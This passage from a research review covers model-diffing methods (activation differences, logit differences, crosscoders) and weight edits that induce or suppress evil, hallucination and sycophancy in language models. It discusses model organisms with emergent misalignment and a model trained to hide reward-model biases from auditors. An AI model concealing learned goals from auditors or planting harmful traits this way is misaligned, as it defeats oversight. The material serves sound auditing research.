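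Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker control to overlap between the vectors, but that can't be the whole explanation if interference means disagreement. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) measures interference by how much the task vectors vary at each weight, so identical vectors of equal size have none. Overlap could still do harm because the shared part accumulates. Adding five vectors at strength 0.4 applies each trait-specific part at 0.4 but the shared part at 2.0. This would fit the finding that instruction-following began to suffer once the strengths exceeded a total of 2.0, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

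Whether two vectors interfere also depends on the prompt. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, studied vectors for skills such as coding, mathematics and safe responding. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. If two task vectors a and b act independently, the merged model's logits should be

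logits(a) + logits(b) − logits(reference)

They measured the merged model's deviation from this prediction as a percentage of the shift in its probabilities from the reference model's. On code prompts, the deviation was about six percentage points greater for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics. On mathematics prompts, the difference was only 0.1 points. In a further test with public code prompts, putting the same prompts into the training format reduced the difference from 6.9 points to 0.3.

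These were skills, not personality traits, but the result suggests caution about any personality test that uses only one format. Two traits could combine without interfering with each other in answers to interview questions, yet interfere in an ordinary chat.

### Adding a trait to another model

Adding a vector to a different model is a better test than adding it to its own reference, where success is guaranteed. Sun and colleagues added personality vectors to models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for other purposes. The high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score of a model role-playing Beethoven from 2.4 to 3.9. With the low-conscientiousness vector, a model role-playing Voldemort answered a question about planning with "Plans are for the weak. I do not make plans, I act." The trait changed while the character remained recognizable. But they applied the character's own vector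 at strength 0.6 and the personality vector at 1.4, which weakened the character and exaggerated the trait.

The vectors also worked in other languages, although the training dialogues were in English. In a Korean model, the high vector raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44, but the low vector only reduced it to 3.00. In a Chinese model, the high vector raised it from 2.25 to 3.75, and the low vector reduced it to 2.13. Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode underlying traits and not just English expressions.

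Ten human judges compared how a high-trait and a low-trait version of a model that interprets images replied to each of 200 photographs. People with known Big Five scores had liked these photographs. The judges tended to find that the version matching the trait of the person who liked a photograph responded to it more favourably.

These results show that a personality vector can work in networks other than the one that produced it. But all these models descend from the same one and presumably retain much of its internal organization. The vector may need that organization to work, and it couldn't be added at all to a model with differently shaped weight matrices. The results therefore don't show that the vector describes the trait independently of the network.

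### Prompted and fine-tuned models compared

To see how the vectors affect the computation, Sun and colleagues compared activations layer by layer. On the questionnaire items, the similarity between the reference model and the fine-tuned models fell steadily with depth, with larger drops after about layer 16. On mathematics problems, they found no significant difference. In the third comparison, mentioned earlier, the prompted reference model and the fine-tuned models had a similarity above 0.90.

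They interpret a personality vector as a steering signal that highlights features already in the reference model and does not fully encode the trait itself. This is plausible, and *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) presents a theory connecting steering vectors with direct edits to weight matrices. But the similarity figure is poor evidence for this interpretation. Suppose the reference activation is (10, 0), the prompt adds (0, 1), and fine-tuning adds (0, −1). The two changes are exact opposites, yet the cosine similarity between (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98 because both activations keep the large component of the reference.

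A better test would subtract the reference activations before comparing the changes from prompting and fine-tuning, with prompts for other personalities as a control. The case for shared features would be much stronger if the agreeable prompt and the agreeable fine-tuning shifted the activations in the same direction and the disagreeable prompt did not.

### Task vectors without training

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, build a weight edit that resembles a task vector without fine-tuning anything. They studied three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The procedure is:

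1. Ask the model 20 questions under system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and have a second model discard incoherent replies and replies that don't show the intended behaviour.
2. Average the activations over each group of replies and subtract one average from the other. This gives a steering vector s, which they scale to length 1.
3. Add a small matrix to certain weight matrices, so that each one pushes its own output along s.

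The third step is the new part. A weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. The edited matrix is W + α s qᵀ, where q is a list of numbers as long as the input. Its output is

Wx + α(q·x)s

So the edit is a rank-one matrix, which computes a single number, q·x, from the input and adds s multiplied by that number to the output. To choose q, Perin and colleagues decompose W into the input directions it responds to and the strength of its response to each. They flip the signs of some directions so that each has a positive dot product with μ, the average input from the sample replies, and then add up the directions, weighted by strength.

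For example, suppose W multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by 1, and μ = (1, −3). Then q = (2, −1), because the second entry takes the sign of −3. If s = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.04, the average input gives q·μ = 5, and the edit adds 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16) to the output. An input of (1, 2) gives q·x = 0, so the edit adds nothing. An input of (−1, 3) gives q·x = −5, so the edit pushes the output away from the trait.

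Ordinary steering adds the same amount whatever the input. This difference may help explain why the edit outperformed steering even when Perin and colleagues applied both at the same layer and tried a range of strengths. They themselves attribute the advantage to intervening in the weights.

The construction also makes the edit as large as W before scaling by α, so α = 0.04 changes W by 4% of its size. The edit for the evil trait in Llama changed one attention matrix in each of six layers.

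For comparison, they made ordinary task vectors by fine-tuning the model on its own replies that showed the trait. A grader then scored each trait from 0 to 100. To test amplification, they added the edit without prompting the model to show the trait. To test suppression, they prompted the model to show the trait and subtracted the edit.

| Model and trait | No prompt, unedited | Training-free edit added | Task vector added | Trait prompt, unedited | Training-free edit subtracted | Task vector subtracted |
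|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.00 | 63.26 | 95.62 | 95.42 | 0.49 | 8.59 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.03 | 98.55 | 94.54 | 97.53 | 1.85 | 26.02 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.60 | 94.64 | 89.55 | 92.06 | 14.62 | 32.29 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.00 | 61.96 | 74.45 | 69.85 | 0.17 | 24.46 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.46 | 99.80 | 73.98 | 79.94 | 0.14 | 33.66 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.35 | 89.78 | 60.13 | 64.72 | 3.14 | 10.48 |

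The training-free edit produced more of the trait than the task vector did for every trait except evil, and suppressed the trait better for all six. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Perin and colleagues tried five strengths for their own edit but don't describe doing the same for the task vectors.

The two methods affected other abilities unevenly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ordinary vector did better in four of the six settings. For hallucination in Qwen, for example, it scored 79.53, against 74.15 for the training-free edit and 78.54 for the unedited model. The largest gap was for evil in Llama, where the ordinary vector scored 59.97, against 76.42 for the training-free edit and 77.10 for the unedited model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the training-free edit did better in five of the six settings.

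The fall to 59.97 also qualifies Sun and colleagues' finding about mathematics problems. They report activation similarities on GSM8K but not accuracy, and a fine-tuned model can solve fewer problems even when its activations are similar to the reference model's. Sun and colleagues' vectors came from different data and training settings, so they may not have lowered accuracy.

### What an untrained edit can tell us

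The trait doesn't depend on the particular weight changes that fine-tuning makes, and other methods support this conclusion. *Steer2Edit* (2026) describes an earlier method for turning steering vectors into rank-one edits, though in Perin and colleagues' tests it raised Llama's evil score only to 26.69. In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reduced sycophancy in ten of eleven models by weakening the dominant direction of one matrix, and could induce it by strengthening that direction. *First-Order Steering* (2026) does the reverse, approximating learned weight changes with steering vectors. Many different edits can therefore change the same trait, which makes it a case of multiple realization, at least with respect to the edits.

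The training-free edit is also too simple to contain much of the trait. In each matrix, it reads one number and pushes in one direction. That can't specify what a malicious answer about money or medicine should contain, so the rest of the network must supply the content. The model could already produce such answers when prompted, since the steering vector came from its prompted replies. In this case, the edit looks much more like a trigger for the trait than a realizer of it.

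An ordinary task vector may do more than trigger existing behavior. Fine-tuning could reach similar scores by creating a new mechanism, and the ordinary evil vector did have a much stronger effect on Llama. Perin and colleagues tested suppression on models made evil by a prompt, not by fine-tuning. Subtracting the training-free edit from a model fine-tuned to be evil would help settle the question. If the trait disappeared, the edit and fine-tuning would probably share a mechanism, but if it survived, fine-tuning must have produced the trait in another way.

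Their tests on other material also suggest that the induced trait is narrower than its score implies, and some way short of a stable tendency across many situations. Adding the evil edit to Llama raised the evil score from 0 to 63.26 on questions designed to reveal the trait, but lowered the score on Moral Stories, a test of moral judgment, only from 50.06 to 45.70. Eleven of twelve such comparisons on Llama went in the expected direction, mostly by a few points.

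### Whether the difference contains only the trait

Sun and colleagues' subtraction results and the loss of mathematical ability both show that an ordinary task vector contains more than its trait. The training-free edits also affect other traits, even though they come from a contrast between replies with and without the target trait. Subtracting the hallucination edit from Qwen reduced its prompted evil score from 69.85 to 0.02, slightly more than subtracting the evil edit did, and its sycophancy score from 64.72 to 6.61. In Llama, the hallucination edit reduced evil from 95.42 to 26.22, but the evil edit only reduced hallucination from 97.53 to 93.79.

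Perhaps the three traits share part of their mechanism. A more mundane explanation is that subtracting any of the steering vectors may weaken the model's tendency to play the character the prompt describes, because all the vectors contrast prompts that encourage bad behaviour with prompts that discourage it. Testing the edits on prompts for harmless characters, such as a pirate or a cheerful shopkeeper, would help distinguish these explanations.

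Spill-over can look like success when researchers combine edits. Perin and colleagues subtracted all three edits from Llama and reduced sycophancy to 1.94, compared with 14.62 for the sycophancy edit alone, while the mathematics score stayed at 79.15. But the coherence of replies in the sycophancy test fell from 90.24 to 61.14. The three ordinary task vectors together reduced the mathematics score to 32.90 and left hallucination at 44.71, higher than the 26.02 for the hallucination vector alone.

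Weight differences can also persist after the behaviour they produced has changed. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that a behaviour suppressed by a weight edit can return after ordinary further training, even though the edit remains almost intact.

One way to isolate the trait is to fine-tune two models, one with the trait and one without it, and subtract one set of weights from the other. In the notation used above, (c + t) − (c − t) = 2t, so the changes common to both models cancel out. Contrastive weight steering, one of the methods that Perin and colleagues compare with their own, works roughly like this. It reduced prompted hallucination in Llama from 97.53 to 3.26, but the model then solved only 0.30% of the mathematics problems. Side effects that differ between the two training runs don't cancel, and the researchers multiply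 them along with the trait, in this case by six.

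## What average differences in activations and outputs reveal

Researchers can translate an activation difference into words, whereas they can't read a task vector directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* presents a simple translation method, the Activation Difference Lens, and tests how much it reveals about a model's fine-tuning to someone who has never seen the training data.

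### How the Activation Difference Lens works

The researchers run the reference model and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 texts from a general corpus, which have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Then they:

1. take the activation difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens of every text;
2. average the differences over all the texts, which gives one vector for each of the five positions;
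3. translate each vector into a list of tokens;
4. steer the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answers 20 everyday prompts, and compare the answers with its normal ones.

Averaging the differences across texts keeps what fine-tuning added regardless of the input, and loses most of what it added only in response to particular inputs. For example, if the differences on three texts are (3, 1), (−2, 1) and (−1, 1), their mean is (0, 1), because the first number varies between texts and cancels out while the second stays the same.

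The researchers translate the difference into tokens in two ways. The Logit Lens treats the difference as the model's final activation and applies the model's last step, which turns an activation into a score for every token. Patchscope, which worked better here, uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?". The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled version of the difference, and the model tends to continue with a word that the difference resembles. The example words affect the result, so the researchers use three sets and keep only the tokens that rank high with all three.

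They test the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty have learned false facts, for instance that professional bakers use frozen butter or that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban. Six show emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice. Another six play a guessing game in which they must not reveal a secret word, and one prefers cats. (Delta-Crosscoder, a method for finding features that differ between two models, uses the same kinds of model organism.)

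At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the fine-tuning. Steering gave similar clues. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model offered "a cozy cat coffee", and the model trained on risky financial advice began to promote high-growth stocks.

### What an investigator can learn from the differences

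Someone who already knows the answer can easily see a pattern in a list of tokens. The researchers therefore gave the tokens and steered replies to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the fine-tuning. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5 against the truth. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts. Some agents could also ask both the reference and the fine-tuned model a limited number of questions. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 Chat, a weaker model that does not reason before answering.

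The table gives the share of model organisms for which each agent identified at least the broad aim of the training (grade 2 or higher) or described it in some detail (grade 4 or higher):

| Evidence available to the agent | GPT-5, broad aim | GPT-5, detail | GPT-5 Chat, broad aim | GPT-5 Chat, detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% | 97% | 60% |
| Differences, no questions | 82% | 24% | 94% | 39% |
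| Ordinary replies and 50 questions | 39% | 1% | 12% | 6% |

The differences alone helped agents far more than 50 questions did. The guessing-game models were an exception because they openly play the game, so agents could discover it by chatting. The weaker model's grades in the first two rows may be higher only because the researchers ran it once, while the GPT-5 grades are averages over five runs, and an average is less likely to reach 4 than a single run.

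The headline figure of 91% depends on a low threshold. For a model with emergent misalignment, an agent could score a 2 by naming the general subject of the training, such as medicine, without noticing that anything was wrong with the advice. A 3 required some awareness of the problem, and a 5 required the agent to name the subject and clearly state that the training was unsafe. When the agent had the differences but could not ask the models questions, it detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

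### Replacing the component along the difference

An agent's success shows that the difference contains information about the training. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses this information. To test that, the researchers run both models on the same text and replace one component of the fine-tuned model's activation with the reference model's:

h′ = P h(reference) + (I − P) h(fine-tuned)

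P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the mean difference, and I − P keeps the rest. With the direction (0.6, 0.8), a fine-tuned activation of (5, 5) and a reference activation of (1, 2), the calculation is:

- The fine-tuned activation has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along the direction. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6).
- The reference activation has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which as a vector is (1.32, 1.76).
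- Adding the two gives (2.12, 1.16).

The new activation has the reference model's component along the chosen direction and matches the fine-tuned model in all directions perpendicular to it. Ordinary ablation would have set that component to 0, a value neither model had on this text, so replacement is less likely to do damage just by producing an unusual activation.

The researchers applied this replacement to small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on three sets of false facts, then measured how well the models predicted the next token. All three models got worse at predicting the training documents. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting unrelated text, so the shift had been improving their predictions on the training documents while worsening them on other text. Gemma got slightly worse on unrelated text, but replacing other directions had a similar effect. The researchers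 suspect that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that mixing in the reference model's activations along any direction disrupts the model.

Each control vector was the difference between the reference model's activations at two random positions in chat data. This is a more careful control than the usual random vector, which might point in a direction the network ignores and so make any real direction look important. Across 64 such differences, the average effect was close to zero, except in Gemma.

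This is good evidence that the direction affects the model's predictions. But the test measured how well the models predicted documents about cakes and drug approvals, and none of these models had acquired a trait. To test whether the direction contributes to a trait, researchers would have to replace it in a model that has one, such as the model trained on risky financial advice, and grade the replies for misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation comes closer because they counted malicious replies.

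### Overfitting as an explanation

A model trained on false baking tips carries a trace of baking into the first few words of an unrelated web page. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training set that don't hold elsewhere. Every document in the baking set is about cake, so the model can lower its error on all of them by favoring cake at every token, even before it has read anything to suggest the subject. Training doesn't penalize this bias because the set contains no documents about anything else.

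If that is right, adding other documents should weaken the trace. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even one web text for every ten false-fact documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With two web texts per false-fact document, steered replies were barely more similar to the training data than unsteered ones, and in the replacement test the direction had about half its former effect on the training documents.

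Mixing also made it harder for the models to learn the false facts. This effect was largest in the Llama model, whose trace disappeared at the smallest amount of web text, and milder in the other two. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the learning of the false facts.

Other changes to the training made less difference. Most of the 33 model organisms were trained with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. Training all the weights left slightly stronger traces. The researchers also removed the component along the mean differences throughout fine-tuning, so that the model couldn't use those directions. Much of the trace still appeared, presumably along other directions.

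### The trait or the topic of the training data

The mean difference therefore seems to reflect whatever was constant across the training data. For models trained on false facts, this is the topic of those facts. When a model acquires a trait through training, the difference could reflect the topic of the data, the trait or both.

The average difference is generally likely to reflect mostly the topic of the fine-tuning data, because the first five tokens of a random web page rarely present a situation in which a trait would show. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by (0, 1) on every text because of the topic, and by a further (4, 0) because of the trait on the one text in a hundred where the trait shows. The mean difference is then (0.04, 1). The trait's shift is four times as large as the topic's where it occurs, but averaging over all the texts reduces it to 0.04, compared with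 1 for the topic.

The results for one model trained on risky financial advice fit this expectation. Its top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options", "investments", "high" and "should". Most of these words would presumably also appear for a model trained on prudent financial advice, so such a model would be a useful control.

The steered replies look more like evidence of a trait. One began "Triple the risk to make returns?", and the agent received a score of 5 for concluding that the model recommends extreme behaviour even outside finance. But the researchers steered the fine-tuned model, which was already reckless, so the difference could have only pushed the conversation towards finance. Adding the same vector to the reference model would test this. If that model also began to promote reckless investments, the vector would have to carry more than the topic of finance.

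The cat-loving model is the best evidence that the activation difference reflects more than the visible topic of the training data. The model learned from number sequences generated by another model with the same preference. If the difference reflected only the visible topic, the tokens should have been about numbers, but they included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger", so the difference carried something about what the model had acquired. Still, the object of a preference is also a kind of topic, and a list of cat words doesn't show whether a model loves cats or fears them. The steered replies did suggest affection, since they repeatedly used "purr" and "love", but here too the steered model already had the preference. The researchers tested only one such model because they found no other publicly available one with a reliable preference.

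The researchers also retrained models on bad financial, medical and sports advice, with and without ordinary chat data mixed in. Adding chat data weakened the traces, as it had for false facts, but the misalignment persisted and fell only slightly for some of the subjects. The subject of the advice made much more difference to the misalignment than adding chat data did. A model can therefore keep the trait after losing most of the trace, so the strength of the trace is a poor guide to the strength of the trait. The remaining trace could still belong to the trait, since agents given the activation differences continued to outperform agents allowed 50 questions.

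The overfitting explanation also suggests a better experiment. In each of these datasets, the bad advice was all harmful and all about one subject. If a model were trained on reckless advice about hundreds of subjects, the examples would have only recklessness in common, and a mean difference should reveal it if it can reveal traits at all. Sun and colleagues' personality vectors would suit this test if the dialogues behind each vector share a personality but vary enough in subject.

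### Broad training leaves little trace

The traits most users encounter come from broad post-training on many subjects. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* also examines this kind of training by comparing the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models. The mean differences gave no more relevant tokens than the models' ordinary activations did, and steering with them didn't make replies more like typical chat data. The exception was one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where seven of the top tokens were Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of". It is unknown whether these phrases reflect the post-training data, because the developers haven't released it.

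*The Personality Illusion* found that assistant training changes a model's self-reported traits, so broad training can apparently alter a model's character without leaving a trace that this method can detect. The evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because the grader had only a general description of chat training and might have marked as irrelevant words that reflected a change of character, such as "happy" or "sorry".

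Models adapted to a field fall between the two extremes. The researchers examined three versions of a Qwen model that can interpret images, one trained on biomedical pictures, one on food and one on satellite pictures. These datasets were more varied than the false-fact documents, and the traces were much fainter. An agent that saw only the differences still did better than the chat-only agent that could ask 50 questions. It did worse when it could also ask the model five questions. The agents often mentioned the right answer at first and then got sidetracked, for example by describing imaginary pictures to the model and asking for the descriptions back.

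### Differences in output probabilities

Researchers can also compare the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the reference model's logits from the fine-tuned model's, again on unrelated text. It typically takes the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 web texts and, at each of these 30,000 positions, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear on. The method requires access only to the models' logits, but both models must divide text into the same tokens.

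Counting the lists on which a token appears reveals small but consistent changes. A rise of 3 in a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 20, which would raise a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. Someone reading the model's replies would rarely see the token at either probability, but it could appear on thousands of lists.

In a test on Qwen models trained on false baking facts, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of training documents and web text, and it was more helpful to an agent. The comparison somewhat favors Diff Mining, because Kocher and colleagues used the Logit Lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, and the Patchscope version generally gives better results. The test also covered only one set of false facts.

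A harder test used a model from an auditing game, in which teams try to uncover what someone has hidden in a model. The model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, which score replies during training. One claim is that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. The model was then trained to conceal what it had learned. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate", "atomic" (for a claim that reward models favour atomic numbers) and "Kotlin", a programming language. The tokens it found also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which fit a claim about replies in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which fits one about probabilities.

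The figure of a third depends on having the list of 52 to check against. "Kotlin" appeared on 14.9% of the lists, but "population" and "Hindi", which also count as matches, appeared on 7.7%, as often as the word "for". An auditor who didn't know the answers would have had little reason to pick out "population" or "Hindi". A token also identifies only the subject of a belief. The model believes that reward models penalize a particular feature of Kotlin code, but the word "Kotlin" doesn't indicate a penalty.

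Much the same is true of a persona that Kocher and colleagues examined, a model trained to love mathematics. Its leading tokens were words for mathematics in many languages, as they might be for a model trained on mathematics textbooks. For a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, however, the leading tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright". These words reflect a manner of thinking aloud rather than a subject, and they appeared even though the reference texts were ordinary web pages. So an average over unrelated text can reveal a general style, at least if the style has its own vocabulary. Agreeableness might show up through words such as "absolutely" or "certainly", but it is hard to think of words that would mark a willingness to give harmful advice.

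Some tokens reflect neither the topic nor a trait, so the list would be misleading as a description of the model's new character. When the fine-tuning data included web text, pornographic and vulgar words often rose in the rankings. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contained such language, and that earlier instruction training had suppressed these words and further training on web text made them more likely again.

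A model may also have learned several things at once. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorization to group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings, so the groups reflected the data's format as well as its subjects.

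### Amplifying the difference

Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed a different use of logits in 2025. They exaggerate the difference while the model is writing, so that rare behaviours become common enough to notice:

amplified logits = fine-tuned + α(fine-tuned − reference)

Suppose the model has only two possible continuations. The ordinary one has a logit of 4 in both models. The harmful one has a logit of −4 in the reference model and −1 after fine-tuning, which raises its probability from 0.03% to 0.7%. Amplification with α = 1 gives the harmful continuation a logit of 2 and a probability of 12%. With α = 2, the logit is 5 and the probability is 73%.

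This produces a whole reply, in which a trait is easier to recognize than in a list of tokens. Choosing the strength α is difficult, however. Kocher and colleagues point out that a change may affect only very unlikely tokens, and the strength needed to bring them into the reply may make the model incoherent.

### Comparing replies alone

The simplest comparison uses only the models' replies. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of finding systematic differences between two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts.

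In the first method, a language model describes how each pair of replies differs. A program groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". In the second method, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processes the replies, and the researchers look for latents that are active more often on one model's replies than on the other's. Because these latents come from the reader, they describe the text the two models wrote and don't show the models' own activations.

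Kempf and colleagues then had a judge model check each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. They measured its frequency, which is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears, and its accuracy, which is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis points to the right model. The two approaches did about equally well on both measures, but the simpler one described behaviour at a more useful level. For one pair of models, it found that one model uses tables to organize information, while the autoencoder approach found more vertical bars and hyphens.

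For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both approaches showed that the model encourages harmful actions. The hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). At that rate, 20 ordinary prompts would show no harmful advice about half the time, which may be one reason the chat-only agents described earlier did so poorly. Given enough replies, though, simply reading them was enough to describe the trait itself, which a list of words such as "stocks, options, investments" doesn't do. Reading them also revealed a side effect, which was that the fine-tuned model's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the reference model.

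Both versions of the approach failed on a Gemma model trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. They reported only side effects, such as shorter and less detailed replies. Kempf and colleagues found that the assumption never surfaced in the replies to their prompts, few of which were relevant to it, so no method that examined only those replies could have detected it. The model still had the disposition, but showing it in replies would have required relevant questions, such as what to wear to a wedding. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have helped.

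Comparing replies works even when a developer keeps the weights private. Kempf and colleagues found undocumented changes in style between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The stable version was more conversational and used more narrative, while the preview used more headings, tables and mathematical notation. They confirmed part of this by counting the replies with a table, which made up 0.7% of the stable version's replies and 13.9% of the preview's.

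### Detecting a change and locating it

Comparing the replies of the base and fine-tuned models can detect a trait change, showing that the model has acquired a trait and which one, but it can't locate the change, which means finding the part of the network responsible. Comparing logits can't locate it either, because logits combine the contributions of every layer, so a change anywhere in the network could produce the same rise in the logit for "chocolate".

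An activation difference at the middle layer doesn't show that fine-tuning changed that layer, because the residual stream carries earlier changes forward. For example, fine-tuning might alter only the fourth of 30 layers, making it add an extra (0, 1) at every token. If the later layers don't change this addition, the difference is (0, 1) at layer 4 and at all 26 layers after it, including the middle layer, where training changed nothing.

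Checking several layers still doesn't show where the difference arises. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports readings at four depths in two models. The tokens became more relevant towards the output, while steering worked best in the middle. The difference doesn't necessarily arise in the layers where it is easiest to read or use. The replacement test is more informative because it shows that later layers use what passes through the middle layer along that direction, but it can't show which earlier weights put it there.

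To locate the change, researchers could reset the weights to their reference values one layer at a time and check when the behaviour disappears. Measuring the trace alone wouldn't be enough, because the experiments with mixed data show that a trace can fade while the misalignment remains.

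## Features found in only one of the two models

A trait appears only in some situations, so averaging activations over unrelated text loses most of it. A sparse dictionary can do better because it can give a feature its own latent even if the feature appears in only one text in a thousand. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder on each model, the two sets of latents are in different orders and may divide up the same concept differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both models at once.

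### How a crosscoder works

Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at the same layer. For each latent it computes a single strength:

f = max(0, e(base)·h(base) + e(chat)·h(chat) + b)

Training sets the vectors e(base) and e(chat) and the number b, so that most latents have a strength of zero on any given token. The crosscoder then rebuilds both activations from the same strengths, but with a separate direction for each model:

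rebuilt h(base) = f₁d₁(base) + f₂d₂(base) + … + c(base)

rebuilt h(chat) = f₁d₁(chat) + f₂d₂(chat) + … + c(chat)

For example, a latent with a strength of 3, a base direction of (1, 0) and a chat direction of (1, 1) adds (3, 0) to the base model's rebuilt activation and (3, 3) to the chat model's. The constants c(base) and c(chat) are the same for every text.

Training minimizes the squared error of both reconstructions plus a penalty, which adds up the following quantity over all latents:

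λ × f × (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a direction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If only the chat model has a concept, the latent's base direction does nothing to improve the reconstruction, and the penalty shrinks it towards zero. The two lengths should therefore show which model a latent belongs to. Minder and colleagues compare them using the relative norm difference:

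Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / the larger of the two)

They call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is at most 0.1. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 2. If its base direction has length 0.5, Δ is ½ × (1 + 1.5/2) = 0.875, which falls outside all three classes. If its base direction has length 0.1, Δ is 0.975 and the latent is chat-only. A chat-only latent can therefore have a base direction up to a fifth as long as its chat direction.

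The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, which pushes short directions to zero much harder than treating the two as one long vector would. If the base direction has length 0.5 and the fine-tuned direction has length 2, the sum is 2.5, and deleting the base direction lowers it by 0.5. The length of the single vector would be √(2² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06, and deleting the base direction would lower it by only 0.06.

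Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand latents in each exclusive group. Some of the base-only latents represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways Claude is trained to avoid. But most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning, and Lindsey and colleagues say they picked interesting ones as examples.

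Almost all the shared latents pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions differed greatly or were even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, so searching only the exclusive latents could miss some changes.

### Why a missing direction need not mean a new concept

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1, the chat model's activation has a component of 2 along its direction, and the base model's has a component of 0.3. With λ = 1, training chooses the length of each direction to minimize its share of the loss:

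- For the chat model, (2 − length)² + length is smallest at a length of 1.5.
- For the base model, (0.3 − length)² + length is smallest at a length of 0, because any increase costs more in penalty than it saves in error.

Δ is then exactly 1, although the base model represents the concept at about a seventh of the chat model's strength. The missing 0.3 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two exclusive latents. A shared latent with a strength of 3 and a length of 1 in each model adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same strength and length together add 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6 and rebuild the activations just as well. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and a concept that both models have can appear as a loss of one latent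 and a gain of another.

In their crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in a few they were almost never active together. In those cases, the two models seem to represent the same concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

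Exclusive latents are harder to interpret because concepts compete for limited space in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain why in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. If a latent reduces the error by 3 in each model that has it, with a penalty of 1 per model, a shared latent has a net benefit of 4 and an exclusive latent has a net benefit of 2. When there are too few latents for all the concepts, the crosscoder therefore learns an exclusive latent only if it covers several concepts at once. In their comparison of two models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts.

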